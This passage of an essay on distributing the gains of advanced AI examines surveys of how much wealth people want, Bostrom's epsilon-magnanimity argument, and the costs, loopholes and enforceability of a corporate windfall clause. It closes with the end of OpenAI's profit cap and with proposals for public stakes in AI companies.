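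It's easy to name a modest age when it's still far off, but I expect few people who reached 119 in perfect health would decline another year. A median also doesn't show how many people want to live forever, and the winner of the race could be one of them. If people did mean these answers literally, the digital exception would hardly matter, because 120 years of good health is a goal for medicine and doesn't require the resources of other stars.

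### What eight billion ideal lives would cost

Economics textbooks usually assert that people's wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this on 7,860 people across six continents. They asked each person to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it from a list of prizes in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The researchers explain in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) that they chose a lottery so that people wouldn't think about the long hours, risky investments or crimes that a fortune might otherwise require.

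In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in a few, including India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. In the United States, by contrast, most people said they would need at least €95 million, according to CORDIS's *Trending science*. The share who chose the full $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39% across countries.

The table estimates how large the world economy would have to be to give everybody these sums. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* notes that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. The table applies the same forty-year conversion to 8.3 billion people and assumes that gross world product is now about $120 trillion.

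| Prize for every person | Income per year | World output required |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $25,000 | 1.7 times today's |
| $10 million | $250,000 | 17 times today's |
| $100 million | $2.5 million | 170 times today's |
| $100 billion | $2.5 billion | 170,000 times today's |

At present scale, an equal split of everything would give each person less than $1 million. Planetary growth would be enough to give each person $10 million, as much as most people in most of these countries say they want. Even the last row of the table is tiny compared with the output of a single star, so none of the amounts in it would require a galaxy's resources.

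These figures probably understate what people would want in practice. People who imagine having $10 million imagine it in today's world, where most people have far less. The money buys household help because other people need the work, and a house on the beach because few others can bid for it. If everybody had $10 million, machines could do the housework, but beachfront homes would still be scarce.

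People may also choose smaller prizes because they think a huge one would make their lives worse. In *Do people believe that you can have too much money*, Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel asked 1,504 participants across five studies to imagine winning jackpots of different sizes. Expected happiness was highest at about £10 million and fell for larger wins. That agrees with the lottery study, but if people just had enough, extra money would make no difference to their happiness. The fall suggests that they expect trouble from being so much richer than everybody around them, and they would have less of it in a world where everybody was rich.

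Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports Matthew Killingsworth's finding that happiness continued to rise with income even among millionaires. He thinks that if money does stop making a difference, it does so at a much higher level than people used to believe. Wealthy people could be happier for other reasons, and the gains from more money could become very small without stopping. But the finding is a reason to be careful about taking the lottery answers at face value.

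The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the economist Richard Easterlin. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten desirable goods, such as a vacation home, a second car and travel, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as incomes rose, people still wanted about two more goods than they owned. Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable*. Bain explains in *Is modern economics built on a lie* that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial proportion had none.

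Economists who reviewed the work objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. Bain thinks this is a double standard, because nobody raised it against Easterlin. He has a point about the reviewers, but their objection is correct. Anyone who owns all ten goods is counted as having no unfulfilled wants, even if they want other things. Broader questions in the same surveys are more informative. Only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and that proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Many people therefore seem to have modest aims, but those aims can change within twenty years.

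The minority with unlimited wants may matter more to whether the winner shares than the majority does. Bain and Bongiorno found that these people tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. The leaders of AI companies and large states are probably not a random sample of humanity in this respect. People with unlimited wants were also more likely to say they would spend the prize on helping others, but their answers about values showed no more concern for others than other people's answers did.

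The surveys cover the range that planetary growth would require. The equal share calculated earlier, $800,000 a year, adds up to $32 million over forty years, which falls between two of the lottery prizes. The surveys are much less useful at the cosmic scale. If energy is a rough guide to wealth, one person's equal share of the reachable universe would be worth roughly $10^38, 27 orders of magnitude above the top prize. Nobody has a considered opinion about that much money, and most of what it might buy doesn't exist yet.

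### Staying ahead of the neighbors

Concern about rank is easier to study. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would prefer a lower income that was more than others earned or a higher income that was less than others earned. About half of the respondents, who were mostly at Harvard's School of Public Health, would have accepted half the real income to earn more than others.

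A much larger survey found a smaller proportion. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put a similar question to 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others got €2,000, choose €4,000 while others got €6,000, or say they had no preference. Prices were the same in both cases. Of the respondents, 32.8% chose the €3,000, giving up a quarter of the higher income to be ahead of other people. The proportion was lower for leisure (25.3%) and debt (16.4%). For a child's IQ, more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

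Behringer and colleagues also checked whether the income question measures concern about rank. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the lower income, even after the researchers accounted for age, earnings, attitudes to hard work and worries about economic growth. The researchers suspect that the question understates concern about rank, because people who are short of money choose the larger income out of need.

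If so, growth could make rank more important. Survey figures quoted by a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias are weak evidence for this. When the choice was between $50,000 and $100,000, 33% preferred the lower income that put them ahead of others. When both sums were four times as large, 48% did. These figures are second-hand and the questions were hypothetical, but the increase makes sense, because people who have enough to live on are freer to care about who has more.

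Concern about rank makes only some kinds of sharing harder. A winner who wants to be the richest person alive could give everybody else $10 million, or a star, and still be the richest. They would object to an equal split but not to a modest guaranteed share. Rank causes more trouble between contenders, since only one of them can come first. Two governments that each care mainly about outranking the other can't resolve their rivalry by growing the economy, and if they cared about nothing else, the cosmic endowment would be no easier to divide than a single year's output.

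### Two ways for sharing to be cheap

If a fraction m of all people control everything and have divided it equally, admitting everyone else on the same terms reduces each member's share by a fraction 1 − m. In Bostrom's example, the coalition contains 90% of humanity, so each member would lose 10%. That percentage doesn't depend on the total amount or on how much people want.

Sharing equally with everyone is a small sacrifice only for a very broad coalition. One that includes 90% of people has already done most of the sharing among its own members. A country with 4.2% of the world's population, about the size of the United States, would have to give up almost 96% of its holdings to bring everyone else up to its own level, and a single owner would have to give up practically everything.

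Abundance makes a different kind of sharing cheap, in which the winner provides a fixed minimum instead of an equal part. If the minimum is F per person, N people receive it and the total is R, the cost as a fraction of the total is

F × N / R.

Here total output is the denominator, so the fraction shrinks as the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe this prospect under the heading "Cornucopia". They imagine a $6 quadrillion economy in which 5% of output would give 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year each, along with futuristic healthcare, entertainment and other goods. That economy is 75 times the size of world output in 2017 at market exchange rates, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries.

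Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, the six doublings needed would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doublings could come every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

With 8.3 billion people and world output of about $120 trillion, keeping the same promise would now require an economy of $6.6 quadrillion, or 55 times today's output. Most of the apparent progress since 2018 is inflation, and eight years of ordinary growth have barely brought the target closer. American prices have risen by roughly 30% over that time, so an income with the purchasing power that $40,000 had in 2018 would take an economy about 72 times the size of today's.

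The cost of the original $40,000 depends heavily on how far growth has gone:

| World output | Share needed to give everyone $40,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Today's | 277% |
| 10 times today's | 28% |
| 55 times today's | 5% |
| 840 times today's | 0.33% |

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the case for a guaranteed income is much stronger near the bottom of this table than now. At present, a similar policy would provide far less, would redistribute a larger part of the economy and might cause many people to stop working. If machines did nearly all the work, the loss from people stopping work would mostly disappear too.

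There are between 10^18 and 10^20 reachable stars, so giving one to each living person would take between one part in 120 million and one part in 12 billion of them, leaving the winner with virtually everything. Bostrom's picture of a galaxy each would take far more. There may be only about half a reachable galaxy per person, so the winner would run out before everybody had one.

### Magnanimity at a tiny price

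Bostrom and colleagues think that in very rich worlds it becomes less important how generous the winner is and more important that it gives something. If 0.1% of a state's output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it wouldn't matter very much whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, but it would matter enormously if it gave nothing.

They call the desirable outcome epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. This would guarantee at least a tiny fraction of total resources to values that take few resources to satisfy. These could include a basic income for every person, works of art, religious or sentimental projects, and help for wild animals. The values must be resource-satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy them, and nobody may object to them except because of the resources they use.

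Their example is factory farming, which a planner who cares mainly about consumers and a little about animals might allow in a poor society because it makes meat cheaper. As the society gets richer, the planner will at some point decide that consumers can afford to pay more and will discourage it. A planner who cares more about animals will do this at a lower level of wealth, while one who doesn't care about them at all will never do it, however rich the society becomes.

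Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for wanting such a guarantee. Many people today would prefer it, particularly those whose modest aims lose out because resources are scarce. A winner who is uncertain about morality would also be wise to provide it, since they can satisfy the moral views that require few resources and still leave almost as much for the others. The paper compares this to a "moral parliament", in which each view gets some representation. Finally, anyone who wants to be charitable, accepts some duty to be, or would merely prefer "to not be a complete jerk" has reason to ensure it.

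People's preferences today give them a good reason to demand a guarantee while they still have some leverage, but don't give a winner a reason to provide one afterwards. The other two grounds apply only to a winner who has moral doubts or some charitable feeling, which excludes a dictator who is certain of an ideology and indifferent to foreigners.

The condition that nobody objects except because of the resources required also excludes many cases. Governments sometimes keep a minority poor because they want it to be poor, and a rich government could keep doing so indefinitely. Growth removes a conflict only if the conflict was about scarcity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to protect values that take few resources to satisfy: many parties with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or the one very powerful party could be a little magnanimous. The first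 seems safer to me, since it doesn't depend on the character of a single winner.

### What donors do when giving gets cheaper

The planner in the farming example shows that cheapness helps only if there is already a motive. We can make this more precise. Suppose that a winner controls R, gives away g, and cares about the recipients with some small weight ε. Let u be the value to the winner of whatever it keeps, and v the value of the gift to those who receive it. The winner keeps giving until

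u′(R − g) = ε · v′(g),

where u′ and v′ are the values of one more unit to each side.

If the winner's own wants run out, u′ approaches zero as R grows, and even a very small ε leads to a large gift. Bostrom and colleagues have this case in mind. If the winner has logarithmic preferences and weighs the recipients' gains in the same way, it gives away a constant fraction of its wealth, ε / (1 + ε), so the gift grows in proportion to the economy. If the winner has linear preferences, u′ never falls, so it gives the same absolute amount however rich it becomes. In all three cases, the winner gives nothing if ε is zero.

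Foreign aid offers a rough test of whether countries give away a larger share of their income as they get richer. In the early 1960s, the main donor countries gave a little over half a percent of their combined national income. They have since become several times richer, but by 2024 the share had fallen to about 0.33%, according to the OECD, which keeps the official count. The United Nations has asked for 0.7% since 1970, and only a handful of donors reach it.

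This looks more like giving away a constant fraction than like giving because one's own wants have run out. If the world economy grew to 75 times its present size and one person controlled all of it, giving away 0.33% would provide everyone with about $3,600 a year. That would transform the lives of the poorest and require no more generosity than donors show now, but it's less than a tenth of the $40,000 in the cornucopia example. Providing the full $40,000 at the donors' present rate would require an economy 840 times as large as today's, or nearly ten doublings instead of six.

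Aid is an imperfect comparison because governments also use it to win influence, and they answer to voters who have their own bills to pay. Individuals can be more generous. Bostrom and colleagues point out that 5% was only half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans were giving. But philanthropists choose their causes, and few divide their money equally among all humanity. Donor countries have never stopped giving altogether, which gives some support to epsilon-magnanimity's expectation of a small share. Their record gives much less support to the expectation that people will give more because they can easily afford it.

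### Paying before the stars arrive

The very small fractions at the cosmic scale would apply only after a long delay. Space probes would need years to reach the nearest stars and about 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy beyond our own. If people lost their wages to automation, they would need another income within months. The winner would have to pay it from what the economy on Earth was producing at the time, so the table of incomes shows the relevant cost for the first years, possibly in a row near the top.

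The delay also affects how much a promise of stars is worth to its recipients. To someone who discounts the future at 1% a year, a prize that arrives in 7,900 years and is 10^34 times as valuable as today's world economy is worth no more than today's economy. Nearly all of the cosmic endowment would take far longer to reach, because it lies outside our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across.

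Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that most of the potential is very far in the future, but reply that the delay may not matter to patient people, and that superintelligence might make more people patient. People who expect to live for an extremely long time, or to spend the wait in suspended animation, have a reason to care about what comes after it. They might care even before such technology exists, if they think it is coming. A more stable social order could also make promises last longer.

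This reply gets the order wrong for somebody left out of the deal. A person needs the life extension before the star is any use to them, and the winner might decline to share the life extension too. Immediate goods such as income, medicine and security have to come first, and these are all human-scale goods.

Ownership of space could still be decided early, since the first constitution of a singleton might allocate galaxies that no probe will reach for millions of years. An impatient winner would lose very little by giving these galaxies away, but equally impatient recipients would gain very little from them. The winner could also use an impressive promise about the distant future to avoid making a promise about next year that would require giving up more.

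### Winners who can always use more

For a winner with linear preferences, giving away a tiny fraction of an enormous total is still an enormous loss. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support roughly 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. One star for each person alive today would account for a proportional share of at least 8 × 10^24 lives, about a million billion times the present population. A utilitarian who thought the recipients would waste their stars would have to weigh the loss of those lives against the satisfaction of 8.3 billion people.

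Such a winner could still have a good reason to promise each person a star beforehand. With linear preferences, giving up a small fraction of the prize is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the rest by a larger proportion. One star per person takes at most one part in 120 million, so the promise would be worthwhile if it made success even one part in 100 million more likely, for instance by persuading a single rival to be slightly more careful. This reasoning doesn't extend to an equal split, which would take nearly everything from a small group of winners. It also applies only before the race is over, because a promise can't reduce a risk that has already passed.

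Linear preferences can even make a settlement easier if the other side's preferences are satiable. Suppose one group wants a comfortable life for its members, and an equally powerful group wants as many happy minds as possible. Splitting the stars in half would give the first group far more than it could use. If it instead took a few billion stars, its members would be about as satisfied, and the second group would have nearly twice as much. Differences in patience can help in the same way. People who care about the next century can take a larger share of the Earth's output and leave the distant galaxies to people who care about the next billion years.

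Two groups can't make such a trade if they have linear preferences for incompatible things. If one wants every galaxy full of minds and the other wants every galaxy left untouched, one side can gain a star only if the other loses it, and a larger universe only increases how much each side can gain or lose.

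## How a windfall clause works and why it was thought costless

Under Bostrom's windfall clause, a firm would give everything it earned above a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year to all of humanity, divided either evenly or by some other universal moral standard. States could make a similar agreement, under which any state whose output exceeded a very high fraction of gross world product, such as 90%, would divide the excess evenly among everybody.

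Bostrom thinks signing would cost a firm practically nothing, because any given firm is extremely unlikely to reach the profit ceiling, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such unlikely scenarios. A satiated winner would also hardly miss the money, but he doesn't rely on that premise here.

This premise works even for a firm that always wants more money. The expected cost of a promise is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount, so a one-in-10,000 chance of owing $1 trillion costs $100 million on average, which a large company can afford. A bigger windfall makes the promise more expensive. If the windfall is 10^34 times today's world economy, no realistic probability is low enough to make the expected cost small. A firm might sign anyway because it ignores such scenarios, as Bostrom expects, or because it discounts the future. But the argument from low probability doesn't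 depend on cosmic abundance, and is easier to defend without it.

The rule for states would apply even more rarely than the one for firms, and it would take less. The United States produces about 26% of world output, so if every other economy stood still, its economy would have to grow to about 26 times its current size to reach the 90% ceiling. A state's own growth also raises world output, and so each additional dollar would raise the ceiling by 90 cents. A state past the ceiling would therefore share only ten cents of each additional dollar, whereas a firm would have to share all of it. Even a state that produced all world output would keep 90% of it. Bostrom meant both rules only as illustrations.

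### The 2020 schedule

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in enough detail for lawyers and accountants to debate it. They wrote the report at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and OpenAI was one of their funders. They define a windfall as annual profit, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, O'Keefe said that a firm's absolute profits matter less than their size relative to the world economy.

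The core of the proposal is the windfall function, a formula for how much a firm owes at each level of profit. It is meant to meet six conditions. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity), and it should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause (adequacy). A firm should start paying small sums before it reaches a windfall, so that everyone can test the arrangements while little is at stake and a court can later see that the firm meant its promise (pre-windfall commitment). Earning more should always leave a firm better off (incentive alignment). A firm that signs should still be able to compete with rivals that don't (competitiveness).

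Bostrom's simple version fails at least three of these conditions. A ceiling fixed in dollars falls relative to the world economy as that economy grows. A firm at the ceiling has no reason to earn more, because it would have to give away everything above it. And since the firm pays nothing until it reaches the ceiling, nobody would find out whether the arrangements worked until huge sums were at stake.

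O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule instead, as a proof of concept:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. A firm with profits equal to 2% of GWP gives nothing from the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

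(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 0.209% of GWP.

That is a little over 10% of the firm's profits. In their second example, which uses 2010 dollars, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects gross world product to be $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, again about a tenth of its profits, or $49 each for ten billion people.

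The next table applies both versions of the clause to a world economy of $120 trillion. The figures in parentheses are equal shares for 8.3 billion people.

| Annual profit of one firm | Owed under the 2020 schedule | Owed above Bostrom's $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion (1% of GWP) | $11 billion ($1.30 each) | $200 billion ($24 each) |
| $2.4 trillion (2%) | $251 billion ($30 each) | $1.4 trillion ($169 each) |
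| $12 trillion (10%) | $2.2 trillion ($262 each) | $11 trillion ($1,325 each) |
| $60 trillion (50%) | $26 trillion ($3,153 each) | $59 trillion ($7,108 each) |

At present scale, then, neither version comes close to providing everyone with a comfortable income. O'Keefe and colleagues find even the third row hard to imagine, because a firm with a 20% profit margin would need half of the world's revenue to earn that much. The clause could pay for a great deal of medicine and poverty relief, or compensate people who lose their jobs, particularly if the money went to those who needed it most. To give everybody $40,000 a year under the 2020 schedule, a single firm would have to earn about 16% of the output of a world economy 55 times the size of today's. That would require enormous economic growth on Earth and an extraordinary monopoly, but no resources from space.

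### What a firm gets for signing

O'Keefe and colleagues' public reasons for the clause are about life on Earth in the coming decades. AI might leave many people unable to find work, and payments could serve as a kind of unemployability insurance. Profits might go mostly to the shareholders of a few companies, who could also gain political power. People with an income to fall back on would be less likely to respond to sudden economic change with unrest or demands for drastic laws. Finally, a binding promise would be better evidence of good intentions than another set of ethical principles.

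Firms might sign the clause because it could win them goodwill from customers and help them recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work. O'Keefe and colleagues cite one study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Signing could also reduce political risk, since a government may be less inclined to tax or seize a company that has promised to share its windfall. As a precedent, they cite Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made embarrassingly large profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

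A board also needs legal permission to give away shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where more big American companies incorporate than anywhere else. Its courts rarely second-guess directors who believe a gift benefits the company, but they expect the gift to be reasonable. They use the federal tax code as a guide, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a settlement that included donations to a museum. One side valued the donations at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

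A windfall payment could be much larger than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the board makes it, and they compare it to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year it gave its chief executive options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company of that size, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, so one who objected only when the payments fell due would probably be too late.

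To show how low the expected cost could be, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a firm had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in 2060, and that it would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they value these payments at $65 billion if they were certain, and so at $649 million with a 1% chance. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in the same dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year; the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, would raise their $649 million figure to about $1.1 billion. A very large company could afford either amount, but calling the clause "costless" is an exaggeration.

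### Where Nvidia might fall in 2026

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under their schedule. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had made profits equal to about 0.06% of gross world product in 2018. They knew of no firm whose profits had ever reached 1%.

To apply the schedule today, suppose that the chipmaker Nvidia makes a net profit of $65.3 billion in a quarter, or $261 billion a year at that rate. The schedule counts profit before tax, which would be roughly $307 billion if taxes take 15%. Gross world product (GWP) is about $120 trillion, so the second bracket starts at $120 billion and the windfall bracket at $1.2 trillion. Nvidia would be in the second bracket, with profits of about 0.26% of GWP. It would owe 1% of the part above $120 billion, which is about $1.9 billion a year, or 23 cents for each person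 in the world.

This example assumes four equally good quarters. If profits instead doubled steadily over the year to reach that level, they would total about $240 billion before tax, and Nvidia would owe $1.2 billion. Either way, it would owe less than 1% of its profits, about the share a typical large American company already gives to charity.

At this level of profit, Nvidia would owe nothing under Bostrom's version, but it would reach his $1 trillion ceiling if its profits slightly more than tripled. A trillion dollars was 1.7% of gross world product by his 2014 figure and is only about 0.8% now. If Nvidia's profits doubled every year, they would pass $1 trillion in about two years. They might well not grow that fast, but for a company in that position, the chance of reaching the ceiling would no longer be so small that managers and investors would ordinarily ignore it.

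Nvidia is also an awkward case because it makes chips, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatures mainly from companies that build or use advanced AI. *Brief #12*, a newsletter from Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share AI's gains, raises the possibility that most of the profits will go to AI laboratories' suppliers or to the businesses that use their products. Competition could also lower prices and so pass the gains on to consumers. If only the laboratories signed, the windfall might go to others and the laboratories would never owe anything.

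### When the promise stops being cheap

The $649 million depends on a 1% chance and a wait of 41 years. The next table changes only these two numbers, so the $488 billion a year stays the same.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until payments start | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| 10% | 20 | $59 billion |
| 25% | 10 | $430 billion |
| 50% | 5 | $1.4 trillion |

The promise would cost a firm in the last row more than 2,000 times as much as a firm in the first. O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive for this reason. They also note that the more likely a firm is to earn a windfall soon, the less willing it should be to sign, so signing is evidence that the firm doesn't expect one. They intend this to reassure companies that fear signing would look boastful. But it also implies that the companies most willing to sign are the ones whose promises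 are worth least.

Even if a windfall is unlikely, the clause costs little only for some kinds of company. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP gives up about a tenth of them, however unlikely it once was to earn that much. For a company with a large, steady business, possible windfalls make up a tiny part of what its shares are worth, so giving up a tenth of them makes a negligible difference. But investors in an AI laboratory may be paying largely for the chance of enormous profits. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) describes the coming public offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic as multi-trillion-dollar ones. A firm that earned $1.2 trillion a year would be worth $24 trillion at twenty times its profits, so a 10% chance of becoming that firm would be worth $2.4 trillion before any discount for the wait. Valuations like these could depend heavily on the scenarios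 that Bostrom expected investors to ignore, though they don't prove that investors expect a windfall.

As a windfall approaches, a firm may also have more to lose by not signing. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a firm shouldn't compare the clause with business as usual, because great concentrations of wealth and mass unemployment would put governments under pressure to tax or seize the profits anyway. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find in a mathematical model of AI competition that firms often gain from joining even after they learn who is ahead, because the clause makes a disaster less likely. So a firm may have good reasons to sign late, but it would be giving up a substantial amount of money in return for these benefits.

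Delaware law might be a smaller obstacle for such a firm than the cost. On the 2020 schedule, the payment doesn't exceed 10% of profits until profits reach about 1.9% of GWP. If profits stayed below that level, even directors who were certain of a windfall could sign and stay roughly within the courts' guide, provided they could still explain how the gift benefited the company.

### Loopholes, investment and holdouts

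The most obvious objection is that firms will find a way around a promise that costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. They might book the profits in a subsidiary, or pay them out as dividends first. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the clause to the whole corporate group, and point out that the law doesn't let a company pay dividends out of money it owes to others. A firm might also sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. But the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose money unless the buyer paid as much as the AI was worth to the firm.

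This last reply is weaker if the laboratory sells early. Suppose a laboratory with no other profits sells a promising but unfinished system for $100 billion, which might be a fair price while nobody knows whether the system will work. The sum is below the first threshold, so the laboratory owes nothing, and if the system works, the buyer can keep trillions.

The clause might also discourage investment. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that windfalls are too unlikely to affect today's decisions much, and that a firm in the top bracket would still keep half of each additional dollar before tax. They add that slower innovation might be acceptable if the public bears much of the harm. But the unlikelihood of a windfall is no longer relevant once a firm has reached the windfall bracket. If an investment earns 16% a year before tax, a 25% corporate tax leaves 12%, which is above the 10% cost of capital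 that O'Keefe and colleagues assume for internet software companies. If the firm must also give away 20% of the profit, the return falls below that cost, to 9.6% if the gift is tax-deductible and 8.8% if it isn't. In the top bracket, the return would be 6% or 4%. Under Bostrom's original rule, it would be zero.

Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed the clause. Responsible firms would then find it harder to raise money, and a less responsible one would be more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, and suggest that firms could pay in shares and issue new stock with a prior claim on the windfall. This seems unlikely to be enough, because investors pay for the future profit they expect to receive, and they would expect the same amount whether the firm paid in cash or in shares of equal value. If new shares were exempt from the clause, they would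 attract investors, but the firm could then keep selling them, buy back the old ones, and end up owing almost nothing.

Bova and colleagues have a better answer, a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody falls behind by signing first. Economists call this an assurance contract. But a single holdout can block the arrangement, whether a Chinese laboratory, a government project or a start-up that didn't exist when the others signed.

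### What a court could enforce

A firm that owed money under the clause would by definition be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and a firm with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues propose some protections for less extreme cases, such as contract terms that make the firm pay the other side's legal fees or give the other side access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. They are fairly confident that the promise would count as a contract, since American courts have long favored enforcing pledges to charity.

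The firm would still have a strong incentive to break its promise. In the example where it owes $488 billion a year, even a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the payment is worth about $49 billion a year, enough to justify spending heavily on a legal challenge.

Remedies are a further problem, at least in English law. The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages. When a loss depends on future events, English courts value it by the chance that it would have happened, and they award nothing if they consider that chance mere speculation. So if a firm broke its promise ten years before a possible windfall, for instance by selling its technology, a judge might value the loss to humanity at very little because the windfall was improbable, which is also why the clause costs little to sign.

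A court can instead order a firm to do what it promised, but English judges won't normally do so if they think damages are adequate, if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent buyer. Drafters could improve the chances of such an order by having the recipients give something in return and by promising shares, which a court is more likely to treat as irreplaceable. They could also let a panel of AI experts decide how likely the windfall was, although the firm would presumably want skeptics on it.

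### How OpenAI's profit cap ended

No leading AI company appears to have signed the 2020 clause. The closest thing to it in practice came earlier, when OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit company to raise money. It limited what investors and employees could earn and promised everything above the limit to the nonprofit that controlled the company. First-round investors could make at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected later limits to be lower. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, the company negotiated those later limits with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples.

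This cap would have taken effect much sooner than a windfall clause. A billion dollars of first-round investment could return at most $100 billion in total. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm can now earn more than that in a single year without owing anything. The cap would also have taken a larger share of the excess than a windfall clause, because all of it would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI (2025) announced in May that it would replace the cap with ordinary stock. Altman wrote to employees that the old structure made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He also said the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he linked the change to unexpectedly high demand for AI.

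Altman's first reason fits badly with Bostrom's premise. If competition makes an enormous windfall less likely, a promise to share one has a lower expected cost, and a company has less reason to withdraw it. The need for capital explains the decision better. An investor whose limit was a single-digit multiple could expect to reach it if the company did very well, even without an enormous windfall, so these limits weren't cheap in Bostrom's sense. Their removal is therefore weak evidence about whether investors would accept a clause that started at 1% of gross world product.

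OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases with the price above that level, but OpenAI doesn't publish the formula in *Our structure*.

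The Foundation is better off than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, and probably worse off if OpenAI earns a windfall. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees could have taken $1 trillion in total before reaching their limits. If the company were worth $500 billion, the old nonprofit would have received nothing, while the Foundation's 26% would be worth $130 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the old nonprofit would have received $9 trillion, while the Foundation would have $2.6 trillion plus whatever it gained from the warrant, the only part of the new arrangement that still works like a windfall clause.

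The Foundation also chooses its own causes. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. Those may be excellent uses of the money, but nobody outside the Foundation has a claim to a share of it.

### Public funds and a global trust

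Most proposals since then would give the public a stake in the companies. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI has offered the US government a stake of 1% to 5% to start a public wealth fund that would share the returns with citizens, and had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. In Engadget, Mariella Moon (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman wants other leading AI companies to give 5% as well.

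Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. He has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give a national fund half of each major AI company. Cameron puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that President Trump is also interested in public stakes, though Windfall Trust describes the ones he is exploring as voluntary. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports that 69% of survey respondents supported forcing AI companies to hand half of their stock to a public fund.

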